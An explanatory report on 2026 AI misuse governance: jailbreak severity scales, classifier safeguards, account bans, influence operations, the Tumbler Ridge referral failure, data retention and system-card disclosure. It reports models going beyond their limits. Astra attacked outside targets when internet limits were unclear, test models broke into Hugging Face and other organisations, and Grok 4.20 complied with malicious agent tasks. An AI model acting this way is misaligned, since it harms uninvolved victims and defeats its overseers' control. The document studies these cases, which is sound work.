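Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported the terms set out in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. By then the pressure extended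 to Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process less than optimal.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The parties to the dispute had no agreed way to describe how severe the jailbreak was. More such disputes will follow, because no classifier will stop every attack. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how long an attacker would need to find a gap, which is most of what a classifier can change in practice. Developers and governments therefore have to decide which jailbreaks need an emergency response and which can wait.

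In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they could already use.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same method works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
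- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the published examples. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a basic database attack copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

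As an exercise, the Amazon finding might score like this on Anthropic's account of the facts:

| Criterion | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | Several vulnerabilities, but one kind of task | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | One exploit demonstration, with no account of the skill or retries it took | Unclear |
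| Discoverability | Amazon took the method to officials | 0 or low |

Only the first row affects the rating, because under the draft rules a capability gain of zero means a finding of CJS-0 whatever the other rows hold. If the weaker models had needed much more expert help to get the same results, the capability gain might be 1 or 2, and the unclear third row would also count. The rating therefore depends on the comparison that Anthropic ran on its own behalf. A government official could accept every number in the table and still want to raise the level, arguing that a method that had beaten the classifier once might lead to something worse.

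The British jailbreak is harder to dismiss. It drew malicious answers to single questions and sometimes worked on longer tasks, so it would probably score higher for breadth. Its discoverability score would be lower because it took experts to find and they kept the method private. Its capability gain depends on whether the answers went beyond what other tools offered, which the institute's short public statement didn't cover.

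A jailbreak's severity score falls as existing tools improve, because it measures how much the jailbreak adds to what those tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, if one company releases a powerful hacking model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models become less severe on this scale, even though the world has become more dangerous. The scale is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be a poor guide to how much danger AI hacking poses overall.

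### Who should keep the score

CNAS drew a different lesson from June, arguing that the government had no standing process and so improvised an order over a jailbreak whose severity nobody had settled. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Under that process, someone other than Anthropic would have run the comparison with weaker models.

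CNAS also proposed its own four criteria. Three resemble Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous its results are and how easily it spreads. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out alone. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, although the difference between answering one question and running an attack matters a great deal in hacking.

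Resilient Cyber's objections come from experience with ordinary software flaws. The security industry has rated these from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly two decades, and many organisations used the ratings to decide what to fix first. But attackers may never exploit a highly rated flaw, yet exploit a lower-rated one on an exposed machine within days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a method that takes such circumstances into account. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same jailbreak would do far more harm in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

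The newsletter's author also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer one owned by a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a broader score for flaws in AI systems. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic is also represented among the founding members, which could make merging the two scales easier.

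Other scoring systems would rank the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale from 0 to 10 in which 40% of the weight depends on how many companies and models a method affects. A trick that works on every chatbot but yields nothing new could score fairly well on that scale and get a zero on Anthropic's. 0DIN's approach suits someone who wants to know how widespread a weakness is, while Anthropic's is more useful for deciding whether a jailbreak needs an urgent response.

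### What Anthropic blocks now

The clearest use of the draft severity scale since July is by Anthropic itself, in its September card for Fable 5.1. The card reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, using "critical" as defined in the scale. This does not rule out a jailbreak at CJS-3, the scale's "high" level.

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a flagged request goes to a weaker model, by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained it on new examples. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly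 go through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained little unless they could get vetted access.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic also began letting all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write, with Claude Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September. It kept blocking searches of compiled programs, which it considers more useful to attackers. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report doesn't specify which kind of code the researchers used. If it was source code, Fable 5.1 would allow much of what they needed a jailbreak to get in June.

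## How is misuse found and stopped after release?

A single classifier flag is too little evidence to close an account, sue its owner or call the police, so developers build a case from the account's activity over days or weeks.

### From a rule to a sanction

A usage policy forbids purposes as well as topics. OpenAI's recent cases include phishing, organised scams, covert propaganda and attempts to further violence. Much of this misuse consists of harmless-looking requests, such as polishing an email or translating an article, that break the rules only because of how the user plans to use the result. Anthropic can also close an account for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as breaking its terms of service or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve (Anthropic, 2026).

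The simplest way to detect a breach is to compare files with a list of known prohibited ones. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files give identical codes. If a user uploads an image whose hash matches a known picture of child sexual abuse, the developer can identify it without anyone having to look at it. Hashes can't identify new pictures, so Anthropic also uses a classifier for those. OpenAI (2025) mentions blocklists and other automated systems alongside hash-matching.

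For text, developers look for patterns across an account, as Anthropic does with hierarchical summaries. Anthropic also finds breaches through its own detection systems and reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Investigators can then start from one suspicious account and look for others that seem to belong to the same group. Developers can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

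Human reviewers at OpenAI look at serious cases and decide whether the user broke the policy and whether to tell the police. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, which is too many for people to review each one, so software must have made most of those decisions.

Companies can sue over misuse as well as issue warnings, suspensions and bans. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to make harmful images with OpenAI's models.

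The rules for reporting misuse to the authorities depend on the kind of harm. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews the reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting threats of violence.

A banned user of Claude can appeal, but the appeal goes to Anthropic, which imposed the ban.

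### Bans, appeals and child-safety reports

Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures every six months on a page called the Transparency Hub.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
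| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The latest ban total is nearly eight times the figure Anthropic (2026) published in January. The company doesn't break the bans down by reason, so readers can't tell whether misuse grew, detection improved, or someone registered millions of fake accounts.

Anthropic (2025) overturned about one ban for every 24 appeals in late 2024, and by 2026 it overturned more than one for every ten. Either the company was banning more innocent people or it had become more willing to admit mistakes. By its own count, at least 42,000 bans in six months were mistakes. If the share overturned on appeal held for all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would be mistakes. That is probably too high, since a spammer with hundreds of accounts is unlikely to appeal, but some people with a good case won't have appealed either.

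OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026 but gives no count of bans or appeals. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* lists 75,027 reports for the first half of 2025 and 947 for the first half of 2024. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026.

ChatGPT doesn't necessarily have eight times as much abuse as Claude, and abuse hasn't necessarily risen as fast as the reports. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one picture. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) counted 613 pieces of content, all found by hash-matching. It now counts reports, and 2,018 of the latest ones came from its classifier for new images. More users, better detection and the change in what Anthropic counts could each account for part of the rise.

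Neither company's page gives the number of users the company has reported to the police over threats of violence. OpenAI lists 28 emergency requests, but those came from governments asking it for data. Both companies publish more under the EU's Digital Services Act, although OpenAI's data covers only activity in the EU and Anthropic's covers only certain features of its app.

The total number of bans also doesn't show how serious the cases were. In June 2026, Anthropic published a closer study of 832 banned accounts linked to cyberattacks. According to a summary by goargulaainews.web.app (2026), 560 of them had used AI to write malware and 54 to move around inside networks they had already broken into. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. These accounts are a tiny fraction of all bans, but they probably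 matter more than most of the rest combined.

A larger gap is that a developer knows only about the misuse it detects. A thousand bans could cover half of all offenders or a twentieth of them. Developers could estimate how much they miss with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose that automated flags find 100 scam accounts and outside tips find 50, with 25 accounts on both lists. The flags caught half of the accounts that the tips revealed, so they probably caught about half of all scam accounts, which makes the total about 200. The company knows of 125, so about 75 remain undetected. This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent, but careful criminals tend to evade both, so the real number would be higher. Even a rough estimate would help readers more than another count of bans.

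### Two propaganda campaigns

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe individual cases. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one group of accounts in Russia and another in Iran. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

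Antoniuk doesn't say what first drew OpenAI's attention to the operators, and a company has good reason to keep that quiet, since the next group of operators will read the report too. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, says that the operators used AI as a shortcut and that this "helped get them caught". NPR reports that they mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. A classifier would let through a request for an ordinary progress report, but these described a covert operation, including a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center. The operators appear to have run it through an invented person, "Mia Clark", and its Latin American employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

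OpenAI then checked how much of the memos was true. In one, the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament had reacted publicly. Other claims were false, and the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

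The politician's reaction affected how OpenAI rated the campaign on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond where it began. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that this was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities. It saw signs of a link to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, a reported successor to the influence operations of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but did not attribute the campaign to a specific group. The bans took away a writing tool but didn't close the research centre, whose employees had produced much of its published work themselves.

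The Iranian group depended more on the model. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles, the first in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. The campaign ran for over a year before OpenAI exposed it, though the group may not have used ChatGPT from the start. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the group's little-noticed social media comments Category 2. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, has since removed the invented journalists' pages, but NPR found one persona's posts still up in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site.

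OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Some of the people behind them come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. According to the February 2026 edition, such activity is seldom limited to one platform. A ban by one company may therefore do little more than send an operator to another.

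Identity checks would make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. Anthropic has begun asking some users for proof of identity, partly to enforce its policies, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, the German broadcaster DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

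OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). About a dozen employees then debated whether to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about chats that described gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a piece by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, reports that the company's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that some employees wanted to contact the police but OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

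OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the attack, as a police spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Once the attacker's name was public, the company found a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. The ban hadn't kept her off ChatGPT, and it may have made her harder to watch because OpenAI had not linked the two accounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

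O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the new referral rule in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. OpenAI no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers the danger imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June if the new rule had been in place.

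O'Leary said the work with these experts dated from "several months ago", so at least part of the revision seems to have begun before the shooting. She didn't mention whether OpenAI had rechecked accounts it had already banned. Rechecking them under the looser criteria might have flagged this account in time, and any company that lowers its threshold could do the same with its old cases.

Two days before the letter, Canadian ministers met OpenAI and asked for direct contacts between the company and Canadian police. OpenAI agreed, and also promised to get better at catching people who return after a ban and to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

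The government then introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. Chatbot companies would need crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, as Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*. They would also have to be open about when they report a user in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. The law firm Torys (2026) adds that each company would publish a digital safety plan.

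In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Four days later, in response to media reports suggesting that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). It wasn't clear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one. If the reports about ChatGPT are right, the failure lay in the model's own safeguards as well as in the decision about the police.

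### When should a company call the police?

One reason to lower the threshold for police referrals is that someone planning an attack has little reason to give a chatbot the target and the date, so reviewers would seldom find the details that OpenAI's old rule required. The police can also combine a worrying conversation with things a company doesn't know, such as whether the person owns a gun or has been violent before. And unlike most mistaken referrals, a missed attack can't be put right afterwards.

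Many people seem to accept this argument. When the Canadian news site The Logic surveyed its subscribers, 77% supported making chatbot companies report suspected imminent violence. Nearly all of them also doubted that the companies would protect their privacy. Subscribers to a business publication don't represent the whole country, but this combination of views is probably common.

The main objection is that most people who write about violence never commit any. As an invented example, suppose that in a year reviewers confirm violent content in 10,000 accounts, five of which belong to people who will attack someone. If the company reports all 10,000, the police get 2,000 cases for every attacker, and many of the others will be novelists, angry teenagers or people in despair. If reviewers can narrow the list to 200 and still include three of the five, the police get about 67 cases per attacker,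 but two attackers go unreported. The real numbers depend on how well reviewers can tell a fantasy from a plan, and nobody outside the companies can judge that without published figures on referrals and their outcomes.

False alarms also hurt people. OpenAI argued that "over-enforcement" could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights. It also points out that reporting to the police is a last resort and does not improve the product's design. Osman (2026) reported similar warnings from privacy advocates about people's intimate exchanges with chatbots. Someone who fears a police visit may stop confiding in a chatbot and so miss its advice to seek help.

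Penalties could make this worse. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties, backed by fines of up to 3% of global revenue, would push companies to monitor more conversations and report more of them to the police. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) had already opposed extending an earlier online-safety bill to chatbots.

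The privacy objection is strong against a duty to report every automated flag, but much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the account and only had to decide what to do about it. The fear of a frightening police visit is also partly about how the police respond, since a designated contact could check records or speak to the family before sending anyone to the door. OpenAI's new rule, which uses a flexible standard and leaves the decision to a person, therefore looks better than both its old rule and automatic reporting. A law that punished companies only for reporting too little would undo much of that advantage.

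### Privacy and the need for records

Account-level detection needs records of past exchanges, but many businesses bought zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Classifiers can still screen each exchange as it happens, but investigators can't review those exchanges afterwards.

When it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping its strongest models' prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and longer if a safety investigation or the law required it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and applied even when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. Customers who objected could stay on older models under their existing terms.

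Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data or use it for anything except safety, but that didn't satisfy everyone. In a forum thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter pointed out that for a company using a coding agent, "all traffic" includes nearly all the code it works on. A hospital or bank may also have promised its own clients that no outsider will store their data, and it would be bound by that promise however Anthropic used the data.

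On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative for these customers called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was testing it with early customers at the time.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September, less than three months after the launch, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Under its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated monitoring continues, but customers can keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control. Anthropic planned to phase this in from the autumn, and in the meantime it let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping any of their data.

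That interim exception is hard to reconcile with the original rule. Either 30 days of records were essential to the safe use of these models and Anthropic was accepting more risk to keep its customers, or they weren't and it had broken its privacy agreements for a modest gain. Most likely, the records matter a great deal for anonymous or little-known users and much less for an established bank.

Storing the records with the customer fits that distinction. It should work when an employee goes rogue or a thief steals the company's access key, because the company will want to find out what happened. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the customer then holds the evidence against itself. Under OpenAI's design, a reviewer gets a signal without the conversation behind it, and so can't easily tell a real attack from a false alarm. The thirty days in Anthropic's original rule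 are long enough to reconstruct a quick break-in, but too short to cover the Iranian operation, which placed articles for 15 months.

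## What do public risk disclosures tell a reader, and what do they leave out?

Customers and the public can't inspect a developer's tests, classifiers or list of banned accounts, so most of what they know about safeguards comes from documents the developer writes about itself.

Developers normally publish a system card with a new model, for people who are deciding whether to use the model or who want to check the developer's claims. According to Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, the system card grew out of the model card, which researchers proposed as a short note on a model's data, tests and intended uses. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages.

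A periodic risk report covers the developer's work more broadly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to a risk update from April and a Risk Report from August, which both cover how the company monitors the coding agents its staff use. Such reports are most useful to people who oversee the developer or review its reasoning, such as the METR staff who reviewed one of Anthropic's reports.

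A developer has to publish an incident notice before fully understanding what happened, because the victims and anyone exposed to the same problem need the information most urgently.

### An eight-page card and a much longer one

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, is eight pages long, including references. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, has 56 figures before its appendices begin.

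| | Grok 4.20 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Harmful requests, loss of control, weapons, hacking, manipulation | Harmful requests, teenage users, loss of control, biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, health advice, factual errors |
| Test conditions | Final version and single-agent mode unless stated; many public question sets | Varies by test; many run on the model without its outer safeguards |
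| Results with and without safeguards | Dangerous abilities measured before safeguards; no figure for how well the input filter works | Separate results for the model's refusals, the added safeguards and the version for vetted defenders |
| Outside testers | Unnamed, with an early version; no findings given | Several named, with findings; four red-teaming firms unnamed |
| Stated limits | A few, such as weak human comparison scores | Many, including short testing periods and questions the model may have seen in training |
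| Link to the release decision | No pass marks; a judgement that risk is not significantly higher than before | Numerical bars for biology; a judgement about safeguards that draws on an unpublished report |

The short card includes some unfavorable results. Grok 4.20 refused nearly everything in xAI's chat test, but when it worked as an agent, it went along with 30% of explicitly malicious tasks without a jailbreak. In an automated audit, it cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when the system prompt encouraged it to, up from 16% for Grok 4. xAI acknowledges this increased vulnerability and describes it as a side effect of following system prompts better. A business that lets customers write their own system prompts would learn more from the audit figure than from the chat test.

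xAI writes in the card that Grok 4.20 did worse than people on a set of questions about genetic cloning, but the card's table shows a score of 0.67 for the model and 0.60 for people. This is probably a simple mistake, though it understates the model's ability.

The larger difference between the cards is what each company does with a score. Grok 4.20 scored 0.54 on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average. Astra scored almost the same on OpenAI's set of virology problems from the same organisation. That was above the threshold OpenAI had set in advance, so the result counted towards a formal rating that required stronger safeguards. xAI set no threshold in its card. It responded to its biology and chemistry results with input filters, which it called "initial mitigations", and promised to keep improving them. That may have been reasonable, but a reader can't tell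 what score would have led xAI to respond differently.

xAI argued that Grok 4.20 didn't substantially increase the risk of hacking because it was no better at hacking than the best existing model. That follows only if criminals can already use that model. If its developer restricts access or screens requests well, an equally capable model with weaker safeguards can add a lot of risk.

OpenAI's card is the better document, but it is so long that many people will read only the summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats that summary as a separate page. It describes Astra as better aligned, though to its credit it also includes bad news, such as that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The overview omits a finding by UK AISI that appears further into the full card. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. When the instructions didn't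 mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by planting malicious code in other people's software. This fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

Samadi compared eight release documents from four developers and concluded that the good ones let an outsider follow the argument from a measured ability to a threshold, a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision. By that standard, a short card could be excellent. Samadi credited Meta's report on its Muse Spark model with separating the risk before safeguards from the risk after them, but noted that readers can gain confidence from a very thorough document before they understand its limits.

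### Reading one claim closely

Astra refused 97.3% of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. How much this apparent improvement means depends on several details in OpenAI's card.

A disclosure may not make clear which version of the model the company tested. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released, so Sol's score here may not reflect the version customers had at launch. Outside testers often get an unfinished model. Apollo Research, for example, tested a near-final version of Astra for three days.

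The system a developer tests can also differ from the product people use. For the jailbreak test, OpenAI sent prompts directly to the model and left out the classifiers that protect ChatGPT. The 97.3% therefore measures safety training alone, and the full product should do better. A developer can also test a more cautious set-up than the one a customer buys. Grok 4.20 comes in a version where several agents work together, but xAI measured dangerous abilities only for the single-agent version, so users of the multi-agent version have no such figures to rely on.

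The comparison with Sol is the weakest part of the claim. OpenAI had attacking models write prompts designed to defeat GPT models, and it notes that it therefore expects older ones to score low. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts on an old model and keep the 100 that defeat it. The old model scores 0% on those 100, but a new model that is just as weak overall might refuse 90 of them because it is vulnerable to different prompts. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which partly guards against a related problem but doesn't make the comparison with Sol fair.

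SecureBio ran a separate test with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol, a much smaller lead than in the first test. It also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%, which is a drawback for legitimate users. The two tests measure different things, so neither result can be used to correct the other, but a reader who saw only the first would expect too much of Astra.

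Last, a reader can check whether the disclosure says what result would have changed the decision. For biology, as for hacking, OpenAI gives no refusal rate below which it would have held Astra back. It also says it will not accept further loss of its ability to monitor its models "beyond a limit", but doesn't give the limit. The biology bars are more informative, but they determine which safeguards Astra needs, not whether those safeguards are good enough. Readers who know how well Astra did therefore still can't tell how close it came to being held back.

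### What developers keep private

OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. Its leaders used the internal version when they approved the launch. OpenAI also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because some users may not have installed the fixes yet. It developed three detailed scenarios of how someone might make a biological weapon, which it showed to selected outsiders but did not publish.

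These are good reasons, but they don't justify every omission. The product names could safely be published once people have installed the fixes. The biological scenarios may never be safe to publish. But an attacker would learn very little from a pass mark for safeguards, because OpenAI could disclose how many failures it was prepared to tolerate without explaining how to cause one.

Commercial secrecy is a separate reason for leaving out details, which OpenAI had already given for GPT-4. Both 2026 cards describe the sources of the model's training data in about a sentence. The lack of detail makes it hard to judge whether the developer removed dangerous material before training, though it matters less for judging refusals.

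Developers can also share sensitive material privately with governments or testers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, found that companies increasingly do this and that their public reporting on their models' effects is uneven. Private sharing lets experts check details that would be dangerous to publish. Everyone else has to rely on the experts' judgment, which is possible only if the experts are allowed to publish their conclusions.

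### Late cards and changing models

A card is most useful before people start relying on the model. xAI's card describes Grok 4.20 as already available to the public when the card was written, so it could not have helped the first users decide whether to use the model. A card can also leave out a version of a model, as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did with GPT-5.4 Pro.

Even a card published on time goes out of date. OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the Astra card. Within four weeks of publication, it had corrected health scores that came from a faulty test set-up, added caveats to the alignment results, removed a chart it considered confusing and reported that it had updated some of the tests. Someone who read only the launch-day version would have the wrong health scores. Logging such errors publicly is embarrassing for the developer, but it is much better than correcting them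 silently.

Models change, and the information about one model can be spread over several documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models related to Astra. OpenAI had first described both in an appendix to Astra's card, which refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards. A customer who wants to understand Luna may therefore need that appendix, the safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 card and at least one later update. Samadi found Google's case for the safety of Gemini 3 Pro similarly spread over a model card, a framework report and a supplement on methods.

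### Scoring openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure disclosure, checks companies against 100 indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reported an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest.

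According to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. They also scored four of the 13 companies for the first time, so the drop doesn't mean that each company became a third less open. If those four had averaged 20, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and adding the newcomers would account for about half of the drop.

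Companies that report on themselves may also score higher, because they can add facts they had never published. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

The index also covers much more than safeguards against misuse, and it scored older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. It is evidence that disclosure was poor across the industry in 2025, but it can't be used to judge the card for Astra or Grok 4.20.

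### When tests reached real victims

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to disclose that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. These disclosures are the best recent evidence of how developers report bad news about themselves, although the incidents were not misuse, because nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Public notice |
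|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, connection made on 20 July | 21 July |
| Three incidents with Anthropic models | April 2026 onwards | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth incident with an Anthropic model | January 2026 | August | After 31 August |

OpenAI and Anthropic both published quickly once they discovered the incidents. OpenAI went public a day after it linked its models to the break-in. Anthropic took six days, though it told its testing partner and began contacting the three victims on the third day. The long delays came before the companies noticed the incidents. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything themselves. Better monitoring of the tests would have changed these dates a lot, while a legal deadline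 that started when the company discovered an incident would have had very little effect.

The first notices were also incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A longer account published on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), disclosed that an internal team had seen models getting forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Readers of the first notice could not tell that OpenAI had missed a warning.

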